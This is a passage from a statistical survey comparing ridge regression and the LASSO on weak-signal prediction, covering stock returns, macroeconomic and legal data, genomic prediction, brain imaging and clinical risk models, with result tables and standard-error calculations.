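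The ridgeless model's error falls as features are added even when none of them has predictive power, so falling error alone is not evidence of learning. With p uncorrelated features, n observations and no signal, the error above the noise is n/(p − n) times the noise variance when p exceeds n. That is a quarter of the noise variance with five features per observation, and a thousandth with about a thousand. As p grows, the regression spreads the same noise over more coefficients, and the forecast error falls toward that of the benchmark. The actual features all derive from the same 15 predictors and are highly correlated, so the error levels off before it reaches that of the historical average.

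Guo, Huang and colleagues trace the original strategy's success to a missing intercept. Kelly and colleagues neither included one nor centred the features, many of which have averages well away from zero, so the regression could reproduce the average return from them. After Guo, Huang and colleagues centred the features, the forecasting power disappeared. Timing the market with the historical average return worked well before 1975 and poorly afterwards, which matches the strategy's record.

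Part of the disagreement also comes from how studies measure performance. A market-timing strategy earns money when its forecasts move with returns, even if they are far too large or too small, while squared error penalises forecasts of the wrong size. The same forecasts can therefore produce trading profits and a negative out-of-sample R-squared. Shen and Xiu's theory concerns squared error only, so a profitable ridgeless strategy would not contradict it.

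Guo, Huang and colleagues prove that if all the true coefficients are zero, the best ridge penalty is infinite, which reproduces the historical average. A weak signal leads to almost the same forecasts. Suppose the 15 original predictors are uncorrelated and together explain 1% of the variance of monthly returns, and the training window is 120 months. The best ridge penalty then keeps about 7% of each least-squares estimate and gains about 0.08% over the historical average. That gain would be two standard errors above zero only after about 20,000 months of forecasts, far more than the record that Kelly and colleagues used, which begins in 1926, can provide. The data are consistent with a zero signal, but the record is also too short to detect a signal of this size.

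A failed forecast can even be evidence of predictability if its error is smaller than overfitting alone would produce. Ridge regression's forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, so its noise variance is the variance of the outcome's noise multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which the forecaster can calculate. Call that sum L. The expected squared error on new data is at least 1 + L times the noise variance, and rearranging this gives

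population R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L).

If L is 10% and the out-of-sample R-squared is −4%, the population R-squared must be at least 5.5%. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* calculates its lower bounds this way, using ridge regression with up to 20,000 random features. The bounds are reliable only if the expected out-of-sample R-squared is estimated accurately, which may not be possible with a few hundred noisy monthly returns. Even when the bound is large, available methods may all forecast poorly, because most of the predictable part may be impossible to learn from so few observations.

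## Out-of-sample evidence from growth, industrial production, crime and court rulings

Stock returns are hard to forecast by any method. Other economic outcomes seem more predictable at first, so they can be used to compare ridge regression and the LASSO over a wider range of signal strength. Shen and Xiu ran both methods on four such outcomes, using versions of the data sets that Giannone and colleagues had analysed for sparsity, and set both penalties by ten-fold cross-validation.

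### Four data sets

The industrial production data run monthly from February 1960 to December 2019, with 119 macroeconomic indicators as predictors of the growth rate. Shen and Xiu trained each method on the data through 1974 and forecast 1975, then repeatedly added a year to the training data and forecast the next, which gives 540 monthly forecasts.

The growth data have one observation for each of 90 countries. The outcome is growth in GDP per person from 1960 to 1985, and the predictors are GDP per person in 1960 and 60 social, institutional and geographical variables. Because there is no later period to forecast, Shen and Xiu estimated each model on a random half of the countries, forecast the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

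The murder data cover 48 US states from 1986 to 1997, with 284 control variables. The training data start with all states up to 1989 and then add a random half of the states, one year at a time. The other half serves as the test data. Repeating this with new random halves gives 104 pairs of training and test sets.

The court data have 312 observations, one for each appeals circuit and year from 1979 to 2004. The outcome is rulings for the plaintiff in cases about government seizure of property, and the predictors are 138 variables, mostly characteristics of the judges. The design resembles the one for murder rates, with random halves of the circuits and 100 pairs of training and test sets.

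The table gives the out-of-sample R-squared. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the random splits, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Benchmark | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | Constant | 15.29% | 15.40% |
| Industrial production | Autoregression | 3.49% | 3.69% |
| Growth of countries | Constant | 6.58% (4.83) | −14.58% (43.74) |
| Murder rates | Same as in Giannone and colleagues | 0.48% (0.84) | −1.01% (2.01) |
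| Court rulings | Constant | 26.27% (7.50) | 20.37% (6.41) |
| Court rulings | Constant and two case variables | 1.89% (3.09) | −3.43% (5.25) |

Ridge regression beat the benchmark in all six comparisons, and the LASSO did so in three. Least squares failed badly in every comparison, with R-squared values between −837% and −14,724%. In the murder data, for example, the training sets grow from roughly 200 to 400 observations, so at some point the number of observations is close to the number of controls, which makes least-squares errors very large.

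Ridge regression and the LASSO tie on industrial production. On the growth data, a handful of splits pull down the LASSO's average R-squared, and leaving them out raises it from −14.58% to −0.56%. If there were five such splits, their R-squared averaged about −280%. The −14.58% average describes the LASSO's typical performance poorly, but −0.56% overstates its accuracy because a forecaster cannot discard bad splits in advance. Without the extreme splits, the LASSO forecasts about as well as the average growth rate, and ridge is still seven percentage points ahead.

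In the growth data, the black market premium, a measure of how closed a country is to trade, was the most influential variable in every model that Shen and Xiu fitted. In an earlier study, a variant of the LASSO selected it and dropped all the other controls. The LASSO can therefore find the most useful predictor in these data and still fail to forecast growth, probably because 45 countries are too few to estimate its coefficient well or to exclude useless predictors.

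### The effect of the benchmark

Ridge regression and the LASSO each explain about 15% of the variance of industrial production growth when the benchmark is a constant. Much of this apparently fairly strong signal comes from the series' own past, because a month of fast growth tends to follow another. Shen and Xiu therefore fitted an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own recent values, in each training sample. They then applied each method to what the autoregression left unexplained and added its forecast to the autoregression's. Measured against the autoregression alone, the other indicators add only about 3.5%.

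The drop is larger for court rulings. Shen and Xiu added two variables to the constant in the benchmark: an indicator for circuits that decided no such case in a given year, and the number of cases decided. A circuit without cases cannot rule for a plaintiff, so these variables predict the outcome almost by definition. Adding them lowers ridge regression's R-squared from 26.27% to 1.89% and makes the LASSO's negative.

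The two figures for ridge regression are compatible. Suppose the two case variables explain 25% of the variance and the judges' characteristics explain 1.9% of the rest. The full model then explains 1 − 0.75 × 0.981, or about 26%. Someone who saw only this total might attribute it largely to the judges' characteristics, when it comes almost entirely from the number of cases.

Changing the benchmark can also reverse the ranking of methods. In neural networks fitted to industrial production, an absolute-value penalty did better than a squared one when the benchmark was a constant (19.09% versus 16.94%) but worse when it was the autoregression (5.39% versus 7.09%). This fits the earlier theory, because when the benchmark includes the strong predictors, only the weak ones are left for the penalised model.

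The court rulings have two strong predictors among many weak ones, which should suit the LASSO, but ridge regression was six points ahead even with a constant as the benchmark. This may be because many of the judges' characteristics also vary with the number of cases, so ridge regression can pick up the same information from many variables at once.

Shen and Xiu find weak signals in four of their six data sets, including the two on stock returns, when the benchmark is a constant. They find weak signals in all six when they use benchmarks that economic theory suggests. Whether a signal is weak therefore depends on the benchmark as well as on the outcome and the predictors. An autoregression or a count of cases is easy to include, so the theory-based benchmarks are the relevant ones for most forecasters.

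A benchmark based on theory is not always harder to beat. Growth theory predicts that poorer countries grow faster, other things equal, which suggests always including GDP per person in 1960. When Shen and Xiu did so, every model forecast worse, and all were less accurate than the plain average.

### Are the gaps larger than the noise?

The standard deviations in the table measure how much the results vary across random splits. They are not standard errors, and dividing them by the square root of the number of splits would understate the uncertainty. On the growth data, this would turn ridge regression's 4.83 into 0.48 and make its gain of 6.58% look overwhelming, even though all 100 splits reuse the same 90 countries and more splits would not add any. The court data have the same problem in a stronger form, because each test set contains only about six circuits in a single year.

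The standard error of an out-of-sample R-squared can be roughly estimated from the number of distinct observations forecast. If forecasts are well calibrated and have an R-squared of g on N independent observations, the standard error of g is about 2√(g(1 − g)/N).

| Outcome and benchmark | Distinct test observations | Ridge's R-squared | Rough standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, constant | 540 | 15.29% | 3.1 |
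| Industrial production, autoregression | 540 | 3.49% | 1.6 |
| Growth of countries, constant | 90 | 6.58% | 5.2 |
| Murder rates | 384 | 0.48% | 0.7 |
| Court rulings, constant | 240 | 26.27% | 5.7 |
| Court rulings, constant and two case variables | 240 | 1.89% | 1.8 |

The gains against a constant for industrial production and court rulings are clearly real. The gain against the autoregression is about two standard errors from zero, and the other three are about one or less. Neighbouring states and months move together, so the true standard errors are larger.

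The gap between ridge and LASSO has to be judged separately, because both forecast the same observations and make similar errors. For industrial production, if the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, the gap measured against the autoregression has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The actual gap is 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish the methods.

The same kind of calculation puts ridge regression's lead at about 1.3 standard errors for growth (without the extreme splits), 1.2 for murder rates and 1.8 for court rulings with the harder benchmark. None of these results is convincing alone, but the three data sets are unrelated, so their agreement is stronger evidence, and the combined lead is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. This is moderate evidence for ridge regression when signals are weak. It may be somewhat too favourable, since Giannone and colleagues had already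 found that most of these data sets favour dense models.

The LASSO's results also varied more across splits in all three cases. That instability may matter as much as average performance to someone making a single forecast from a single sample.

### Industrial production and inflation since 1970

De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, used 131 monthly US series to forecast industrial production and inflation twelve months ahead. Each forecast used only the most recent ten years of data, so there were more predictors than observations. They compared ridge regression and the LASSO with each other and with principal components regression, the standard method at the time.

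The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by that of a random walk, which forecasts no change in inflation and constant growth in industrial production. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the random walk. Each method's results use a setting that did best over the whole period, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

| Outcome | Method | 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 |
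|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 10 principal components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| Industrial production | Ridge | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Industrial production | LASSO, 10 predictors kept | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Inflation | 3 principal components | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Inflation | Ridge | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Inflation | LASSO, 10 predictors kept | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 |

Over the whole period the methods performed similarly, with ridge regression slightly ahead of the LASSO for industrial production and slightly behind it for inflation. Their forecasts were also similar. At good settings, the correlation with the principal components forecast reached about 0.93 for ridge regression and 0.85 for the LASSO.

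De Mol and colleagues attribute this to collinearity, since a few common factors drive most of the 131 series. Ridge regression shrinks low-variance components most, so it approximates a regression on those factors. The LASSO gets a similar forecast from ten well-chosen series because each of them moves closely with the factors. It picked different series at the start and end of the test period, though mostly from the same economic categories. Shen and Xiu's theory excludes this common-factor case, so a tie here does not contradict it.

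After 1985 the advantage over the random walk disappeared for all three methods. Industrial production and inflation became much steadier, and their remaining variation was harder to forecast. A much heavier ridge penalty worked best in this period, bringing the error ratio down to 0.98 for industrial production and 0.95 for inflation. The LASSO's ratios never fell below 1.05 and 1.00, respectively, however many predictors it kept. Weak-signal theory predicts this pattern, but 18 years contain only about 18 separate twelve-month periods, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

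Changes in the economy can matter far more than the choice of penalty. US inflation averaged 6.93% in 2021, and nearly all forecasters missed the rise, whether they used surveys, econometric models or machine learning. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, attributes the miss to training data mostly from decades of low and stable inflation. A simple time-series model estimated on the full sample forecast about 3.5% for 2021. Estimated only on 1973–1980, it came much closer, and a correction based on the forecast errors of 1978 and 1979 gave 6.83%. Choosing the 1970s as a guide to 2021 is easier in hindsight, although Stevanović argues that supply problems, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy were visible by December 2020. Neither penalty would fix this, because both shrink coefficients toward zero rather than toward their values in an earlier period.

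### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) uses predictors built from text to forecast US inflation and GDP growth up to eight quarters ahead. The table gives the root mean squared error of each method divided by that of a random walk.

| Outcome | Method | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 6 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Ridge | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
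| Inflation | LASSO | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| GDP growth | Ridge | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GDP growth | LASSO | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Each method does better in five of the ten comparisons, and the largest gap is about 0.06. Ridge regression does better at short horizons for inflation and at long horizons for GDP growth, which is hard to explain except by chance.

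The GDP results also depend on the benchmark. If the random walk repeats the latest growth rate, and growth rates several quarters apart are unrelated, its mean squared error is twice the variance of growth. Always forecasting the average would then have a relative error of 1/√2, or 0.71. Most of the GDP results are close to that figure, so they may show only that the average is a better forecast than the latest value, not that the text improves the forecast.

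Climate data give a much weaker signal. Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2025), in *Rethinking Climate Econometrics*, forecast the GDP growth of up to 203 countries from 708 predictors, built from 59 measures of temperature, rainfall, humidity, storms and similar conditions. They tested six methods under many combinations of data source, data cleaning, time-trend control and test period, which gave 1,152 experiments. Only 290 beat a constant forecast. Ridge regression had the best average rank, at 2.67, followed by the elastic net at 3.05 and the LASSO at 3.21.

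In Schötz and colleagues' preferred settings, the best model was an elastic net, which explained 0.19% of the variance in the test data. They calculate that a forecast unrelated to the predictors would do as well 2% of the time. Since they had 24 models to choose from, a best result at that level is not surprising. The experiments also reuse the same countries and years, so they provide much less evidence for the average ranks than the same number of independent experiments would.

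They also fitted small models with one to four climate variables by least squares, the LASSO and ridge regression. In all eight models, ridge regression had the smallest test error and least squares the largest, but ridge regression beat the constant forecast in only three. In the two models with a single predictor, the LASSO and ridge regression can produce the same forecasts, since each only moves one coefficient toward zero. Ridge regression's advantage in those two models must therefore come from cross-validation having chosen more suitable shrinkage, which may also explain part of its lead in the larger models.

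Most of the relationships between weather and growth also changed during the sample period, typically between 2000 and 2010. Schötz and colleagues suggest this is one reason the forecasts were poor. Such drift is a reason to shrink coefficients more heavily, even when the original signal was real.

### Where sparse models forecast well

The LASSO treats every predictor separately, but economic data often come in groups, such as the monthly values of one indicator. *Bayesian Bi-level Sparse Group Regressions for Macroeconomic Density Forecasting* (Mogliani and Simoni, 2024) uses a two-level spike-and-slab prior that can drop whole groups and also individual terms within the groups it keeps.

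They applied it to nowcasting, which means estimating the current quarter's GDP growth before the official figure appears. The predictors were 122 monthly US series, and the test period ran from 2013 to 2022. They scored the whole forecast distribution, and lower scores are better. Relative to a first-order autoregression, the best versions of their model scored 0.70, 0.69 and 0.75 at three horizons within the quarter. Another sparse Bayesian model, closer to the LASSO, scored 0.77, 0.73 and 0.76 at best.

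These results show that a sparse model can forecast GDP well and that the form of sparsity matters, but not that sparsity beats dense shrinkage, because the nowcasts were not compared with ridge regression. The autoregression is also an easy benchmark for nowcasting, since it uses only past quarterly growth while the other models use monthly data from the current quarter. A dense model with the same monthly data might have improved on the autoregression by as much. The 40 test quarters also include the pandemic, whose extreme values can dominate an average score.

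Mogliani and Simoni's simulations are more informative about when this kind of sparsity helps. In one set, they generated a quarterly outcome from 100 monthly predictors, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.2. If that is a ratio of variances, the population R-squared is 83%, far above anything in Shen and Xiu's results. With five useful predictors, one of their better models scored between 0.69 and 0.89 relative to the autoregression, depending on how quickly the effect of each month faded. With ten useful predictors, the same model scored between 0.80 and 0.99. In three of the four designs with ten, it was at most 5% better than the autoregression.

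## Evidence from genetics, brain imaging and clinical prediction

Economic samples are hard to enlarge because a monthly series gains only twelve observations a year. Genetics also has many predictors that are mostly weak, but its samples range from a few hundred plants to several hundred thousand people, so we can see how the ranking of ridge regression and the LASSO changes with sample size. Brain imaging and clinical studies add evidence from small samples, and many clinical outcomes are yes-or-no.

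The predictors in genetics are markers, usually single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the DNA where individuals commonly differ by a single letter. Each marker takes the value 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many copies of the rarer letter an individual carries. The outcome is a trait such as height or grain yield. Heritability, the share of a trait's variance that genes explain, equals the population R-squared if the markers capture all the genetic differences. Most studies report accuracy as the correlation between the forecast and either the outcome or the individual's true genetic value, which is known only in simulations.

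### Genomic BLUP is ridge regression

Animal breeders forecast genetic values with a method called best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP). Genomic BLUP applies it to markers. It assumes that every marker effect is a draw from one normal distribution with variance σ_β², and that the noise is normal with variance σ². The expected effects, given the data, are then

X′(XX′ + (σ²/σ_β²)I)⁻¹y.

de Vlaming and Groenen (2015), in *The Current and Future Use of Ridge Regression for Prediction*, show that the ridge estimate (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y can take the same form, X′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹y. The two are therefore identical when λ = σ²/σ_β². If the markers have equal variance and are uncorrelated, this penalty is p/SNR, the best ridge penalty from the earlier theory. Breeders usually estimate the two variances from the data instead of cross-validating.

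The matrix XX′ has one row and one column per individual, and its entries measure how genetically similar each pair is. Genomic BLUP therefore predicts an animal's value from other animals' outcomes, with more weight on closer relatives. Breeders did the same with family trees before genetic markers were available.

Geneticists often scale all markers to equal variance. This enlarges the values of rare variants, so ridge regression shrinks their effects less than those of common ones. Using this scaling therefore amounts to assuming that rare variants have larger effects per copy.

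de Vlaming and Groenen found the published comparisons of ridge regression and the LASSO inconclusive. They considered it reasonable that a small number of causal variants favours the LASSO and an intermediate or large number favours ridge regression.

### Few causal variants or many

Results from simulated traits support that expectation. *Different models of genetic variation and their effect on genomic evaluation* compares genomic BLUP with BayesB, a Bayesian method that assumes most markers have no effect, using 60,000 SNPs and a heritability of about 30%. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true genetic values.

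| Causal variants | BayesB | Genomic BLUP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Genomic BLUP barely changes from row to row, as the theory predicts for a method whose error depends only on total signal strength. BayesB gains much when few variants carry the signal and nothing when ten thousand do. In *Best Linear Unbiased Prediction of Genomic Breeding Values*, BayesB's lead over ridge regression at 50% heritability likewise shrank from 0.085 with 50 causal variants to 0.004 with 1,000.

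Low heritability does not by itself favour ridge regression. *A Fast EM Algorithm for BayesA-Like Prediction of Genomic Breeding Values* reports simulations at heritabilities of 50% and 10%. With few causal variants, BayesB scored 0.869 against 0.777 for genomic BLUP at 50% heritability, and 0.598 against 0.516 at 10%. With twenty times as many variants, its lead shrank to about 0.02 at 50% and 0.01 at 10%. The number of variants sharing the signal therefore affected BayesB's lead more than the total signal did, probably because each of a few variants can have a strong effect even when together they explain only 10% of the variance.

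In a simulation with mice, the best method depended on heritability. *Expanding the BLUP alphabet for genomic prediction* simulated traits for 1,940 mice using 12,227 real markers. For traits with many causal variants, a modified genomic BLUP did best at low heritability and the Bayesian LASSO did best at high heritability. With 1,000 causal variants and four fifths of the mice in the training set, a typical z would be about 0.4 at 10% heritability and 2.2 at 75%, assuming uncorrelated variants. This is roughly the range where the one-coefficient calculation puts the crossover.

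The LASSO predicted a sparse simulated trait better than ridge regression did. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* (Ogutu, Schulz-Streeck and Piepho, 2012) trained both methods on 2,000 animals with 9,990 markers. In cross-validation, the LASSO's predictions had a correlation of 0.506 with the trait, against 0.472 for ridge regression. The gap was wider for the true genetic values of 1,000 other animals, at 0.924 against 0.825. *Genomic breeding value prediction and QTL mapping of QTLMAS2011 data* (Zeng, Pszczola and colleagues, 2012), which analysed the same simulated animals, reports that only eight causal variants affected the trait. The two LASSO correlations imply a heritability of around 30%, which gives each variant a z of about 10.

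### Crops and livestock

With real traits, nobody knows the number of causal variants, and the results are mixed. *Improving the Accuracy of Whole Genome Prediction for Complex Traits* compares methods on 11 traits in 413 rice lines with about 37,000 SNPs. Genomic BLUP and BayesB had the same average accuracy, and BayesB did worse on five of the traits. *Genome-wide association studies and prediction of 17 traits*, a study of the grass Miscanthus, found that the Bayesian LASSO did no better than ridge regression and sometimes did worse, though it compared the two in only a subset of its analyses.

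*Limited haplotype diversity underlies polygenic trait architecture* compares the LASSO with ridge regression for predicting wheat traits from 55,067 SNPs. Each of 50 runs trained the models on a random 90% of the wheat lines and tested them on the rest. The LASSO was more accurate on average, most clearly for traits where individually detectable variants explained more of the variation. Its models kept 155 SNPs on average.

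*Comparison of alternative approaches to single-trait genomic prediction*, a study of Korean beef cattle, varied the share of markers assumed to have no effect. Raising that share lowered accuracy for three of the four traits but raised it for carcass weight, which a few variants with large effects seem to influence. Whether a dense or a sparse model predicts better can therefore depend on the trait, even with the same animals and markers.

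As in the economic evidence, methods that keep every predictor are hard to beat in small samples unless a few predictors are strong. However, the wheat results show that a small sample alone does not guarantee that ridge regression will predict best. Plants and animals in a breeding programme are close relatives that share long stretches of chromosome, so tens of thousands of markers carry far fewer independent pieces of information. Schoen and Wimmer (2014), in *Efficiency of Variable Selection in Genome-Wide Prediction*, add that experimental data often violate the assumptions that variable selection needs to succeed.

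### Human traits and the growth of samples

The formula for z shows why sample size should matter so much for human traits. Suppose a trait has a heritability of 50% and its causal variants are uncorrelated and equally strong.

| People in the sample | z with 100 causal variants | z with 10,000 causal variants |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 270,000 | 52 | 5.2 |

Among 100,000 markers with no effect, the largest estimate would typically lie about 4.4 standard errors from zero. For a trait with 10,000 causal variants, picking out the causal variants is therefore hopeless with 5,000 people but fairly reliable with 270,000.

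Studies with small samples fit the first half of this prediction. *Using penalized regression to predict phenotype from SNP data* finds that the LASSO predicts poorly with a few hundred people and a weak signal, and concludes that it needs several thousand. *Effectiveness of Shrinkage and Variable Selection Methods* reports that genomic BLUP predicted simulated traits less accurately than variable selection when there were 50 or 250 causal variants, but about as well when there were 5,000 small ones. Those simulations used only the causal variants as predictors, and every method's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.5 or more. The simulations of de Vlaming and Groenen suggest that ridge regression is only slightly more accurate than estimating each marker separately when n is below 10,000, but substantially more accurate when n is above 100,000.

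The UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British adults, made large genetic samples available. Qian, Tanigawa and colleagues (2020), in *A fast and scalable framework for large-scale and ultrahigh-dimensional sparse regression*, used 337,199 of its participants and 805,426 genetic variants. They chose the penalties on a validation sample, refitted each model on about 270,000 people and predicted the height of the remaining fifth. Age, sex and ten summary measures of ancestry alone explained 53.4% of the variance in height.

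| Method | Out-of-sample R-squared | Variants kept |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 71.3% | 45,653 |
| Elastic net | 71.3% | 45,549 |
| SBayesR (Bayesian mixture prior) | 70.2% | 667,057 |
| Ridge regression (approximate) | 69.9% | 175,012 |

The genetic variants let the LASSO explain about 38% of the variance that age, sex and ancestry left over, and ridge regression about 35%. Qian and colleagues estimated a standard error of about 0.1 points for each R-squared, so chance does not explain the 1.4-point gap in overall R-squared. Exact ridge regression on all the variants was too large to compute, so they approximated it with an elastic net that put nearly all its weight on the squared penalty but still dropped most of the variants. This approximation might explain part of the gap.

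*Improved genetic prediction of complex traits from individual-level data or summary statistics* (Zhang, Privé and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods trained on 200,000 UK Biobank participants with 628,694 SNPs. The 14 traits had SNP heritabilities (the share of variance that the measured SNPs can explain) between 7% and 61%. Ridge regression was less accurate than the LASSO and the other two methods. Replacing ridge regression's single normal prior with a mixture of distributions raised the out-of-sample R-squared by 16% on average.

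Both results support the prediction that variable selection improves relative to ridge regression as samples grow. Ridge regression would be the best possible method if all the effects on the traits came from one normal distribution, so its worse performance implies that the effects are more uneven than that. An economic sample of a few hundred observations could easily be too small to reveal the same unevenness.

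The signal for height in a biobank is also far from weak in Shen and Xiu's sense. A, the mean squared strength per predictor defined earlier, needs a correction here because neighbouring markers are highly correlated. *Exploring the Link Between Additive Heritability and Prediction Accuracy* therefore replaces the number of SNPs with an effective number of independent ones when it relates ridge regression's accuracy to sample size. If the markers can explain half of the variance in height that remains after accounting for age, sex and ancestry, Dobriban and Wager's formula reproduces the 35% that ridge regression achieved when the number of markers in the formula is set to about 86,000 instead of the actual 805,426. A is then about 3. With a heritability of 73%, that study's estimate for height, the effective number would be about 330,000 and A about 2.3. For comparison, A was 0.088 in the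 running example with 500 observations and about 0.36 in the rough estimate for individual stocks.

Even with a sample this large, the LASSO's model for height kept more than 45,000 variants, so its advantage did not come from finding a short list of strong ones. Qian and colleagues also undid the shrinkage by refitting least squares on variants that the LASSO had kept. The best refitted model had only 13,395 variants and an R-squared of 67.3%, compared with 70.0% for the LASSO fitted to the same training data. Restricting the LASSO to the 100,000 variants with the strongest individual associations also lowered R-squared by about 0.4 points. Many of the variants that improve the prediction are too weak to stand out individually.

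When a trait has a few strong variants, even the LASSO can shrink their effects too much. *Sparse polygenic risk score inference with the spike-and-slab LASSO* (2025) tests a version that shrinks large effects less. Across nine UK Biobank traits, this version always matched or beat the ordinary LASSO. It did better for LDL cholesterol, which has a sparse genetic signal driven by large-effect variants. The minimax theory predicts this pattern for strong signals.

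The choice between ridge and LASSO matters less than the amount of training data. Raben, Lello and colleagues (2023), in *Biobank-scale methods and projections for sparse polygenic prediction from machine learning*, compared several sparse methods on 11 traits and found that accuracy depended mostly on the size of the training set, with smaller gains from better algorithms. Zhang and colleagues' forecasts capture 13% to 62% of SNP heritability, depending on the trait, and they estimate that doubling the training sample to 400,000 would raise this range to 23% to 78%. They also raised R-squared by 14% by letting a marker's expected effect, and so how much its coefficient is shrunk, depend on its frequency, its correlation with its neighbours and its biological function. Moving from ridge regression to a mixture prior gave a gain of about the same size.

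The newest work focuses on making sparse methods faster and their models smaller. *Univariate-guided sparse regression for Biobank-scale high-dimensional omics data* (2026) fits a modified LASSO to 336,442 people and 1,080,968 variants. The resulting models explain about as much of the variance as the alternatives, with fewer variants. *A statistical boosting framework for polygenic risk scores* uses a method closely related to the LASSO that adds one variant at a time in small steps. Trained on 157,204 people, its models predicted about as well as the LASSO and were competitive with ridge regression and other dense methods, while keeping on average 26% fewer variants than the LASSO.

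Two differences limit how far these results apply to economics. In the biobank studies, the test participants come from the same population as the training participants, and the relation between a person's DNA and height is the same next year as this year. Economic forecasters can't count on either condition. Genetic forecasts also become less accurate when the setting changes. Raben and colleagues found that scores trained on Europeans generally lost accuracy in people of other ancestries.

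The small and large samples also come from different studies. Rice lines and British adults differ in many ways besides sample size, so we can't attribute the change in the ranking of ridge regression and the LASSO to sample size alone. The evidence would be stronger if someone had drawn samples of increasing size from a single biobank and run both methods on each.

### Brain imaging

One brain-imaging study, *The effect of machine learning regression algorithms and sample size* (2018), did vary the sample size within a single data set. It compares six methods, including ridge regression, the LASSO, the elastic net and least squares, at 25 sample sizes between 20 and 700. The methods predict scores on cognitive and behavioural tests from Human Connectome Project brain scans. The scans, taken while people rest, measure functional connectivity, the extent to which the activity of two brain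 regions rises and falls together.

When every connection in the brain was a separate predictor, the LASSO performed markedly worse than the other methods. For all the methods, accuracy increased and became more stable as the sample size grew. The findings were similar with repeat scans, other ways of processing the images and other test scores, so the LASSO's poor performance is unlikely to be due to one particular choice of outcome.

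A second set of predictors reduced the connections to one measure of connectivity strength per region. This time least squares did markedly worse than the other methods. The number of regions, probably a few hundred, is within the range of sample sizes, so some samples would be close to the point where least-squares errors peak. The number of connections is far above that range.

Resting-state fMRI predicts behavior only weakly, even in large samples. *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes* applies ridge regression and a related method to scans of up to 20,000 people. The correlation between predicted and actual values stayed below 0.35 for every outcome. For fluid intelligence it reached at most 0.14, an R-squared of about 2%.

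With a population R-squared of 10%, 700 people give an n × SNR of about 78. If as few as 78 connections shared the signal equally, each would have a z of 1, too weak for the LASSO to find among tens of thousands. The connections also overlap heavily. With 300 regions there are 44,850 pairs, and each region's activity enters 299 of them, so one informative region makes many connections informative. The weak individual signals and the overlap both favour ridge regression, and the study's design cannot separate their effects.

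The result agrees with the growth data, where ridge regression beat the LASSO. It differs from the industrial production data, where the two methods tied. The predictors in the industrial production data were also highly correlated, but the signal was much stronger.

### Clinical risk models with few events

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient will have an event such as a relapse or death. They typically have a few predictors that doctors already think relevant, and the scarce resource is the number of events. In a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the standard error of a small coefficient on a standardised, uncorrelated predictor is about

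1/√(nπ(1 − π))

where π is the share of patients who have the event. The quantity nπ is the number of events, so with 25 events nπ(1 − π) stays below 25 however many event-free patients the study adds.

*Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* compares penalties in simulations based on a penile cancer study with 128 patients, 25 events and nine predictors. The study had fewer than three events per predictor, well below the minimum of ten in an old rule of thumb described in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*. The true coefficients in the simulations range from about zero to 0.89. In the formula above, nπ(1 − π) is about 20, so z ranges from near 0 to about 4.

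Every method that shrinks the coefficients without first selecting predictors gave better-calibrated risks, with predicted probabilities closer to the true ones, than unpenalised estimation. Ridge regression, the elastic net and a Bayesian selection method close to the spike-and-slab model performed best overall. Ridge regression shrank the coefficients slightly too much, which pushed predicted risks toward the average, whereas the LASSO was well calibrated. The adaptive LASSO and another penalty that shrinks large coefficients less were the least accurate penalties and kept among the fewest predictors.

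The one-coefficient calculation gives a similar ranking. With these nine values of z and ideal penalties, the average risk is about 0.79 for ridge regression and 0.85 for the LASSO, compared with 1 for unpenalised estimation. The gap is small because the signal is neither weak nor sparse. The mean squared strength A is about 3.7, and only two of the nine predictors are nearly useless.

In practice, the penalty has to be estimated from the same few events. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, noted that this estimate is uncertain and found that the resulting models were unreliable, especially in small samples. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, a guide for researchers, concludes that penalised methods are least stable in the situations where statisticians most often recommend them.

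The uncertainty can be large. The average squared estimate, measured in standard errors, is 1 + A on average, so a forecaster can subtract 1 to estimate A and use the result to set the ridge penalty. The standard error of this estimate is √((2 + 4A)/p). If the nine predictors had an A of only 0.5, the standard error would be 0.67, larger than A itself. In roughly a quarter of samples the estimate of A would be negative, so the implied penalty would be infinite and every patient would get the same predicted risk. In other samples the penalty would be far too weak. Cross-validation also has little information to work with, since splitting 25 events into ten folds leaves two or three in each.

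Selecting predictors adds a further source of instability. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* reviews studies that refitted a model on many bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original patients. In small datasets, the selected predictors changed greatly from one bootstrap sample to the next. In the earliest of these studies, by Altman and Andersen, the range of risks predicted for an individual patient was also much wider than the original model suggested.

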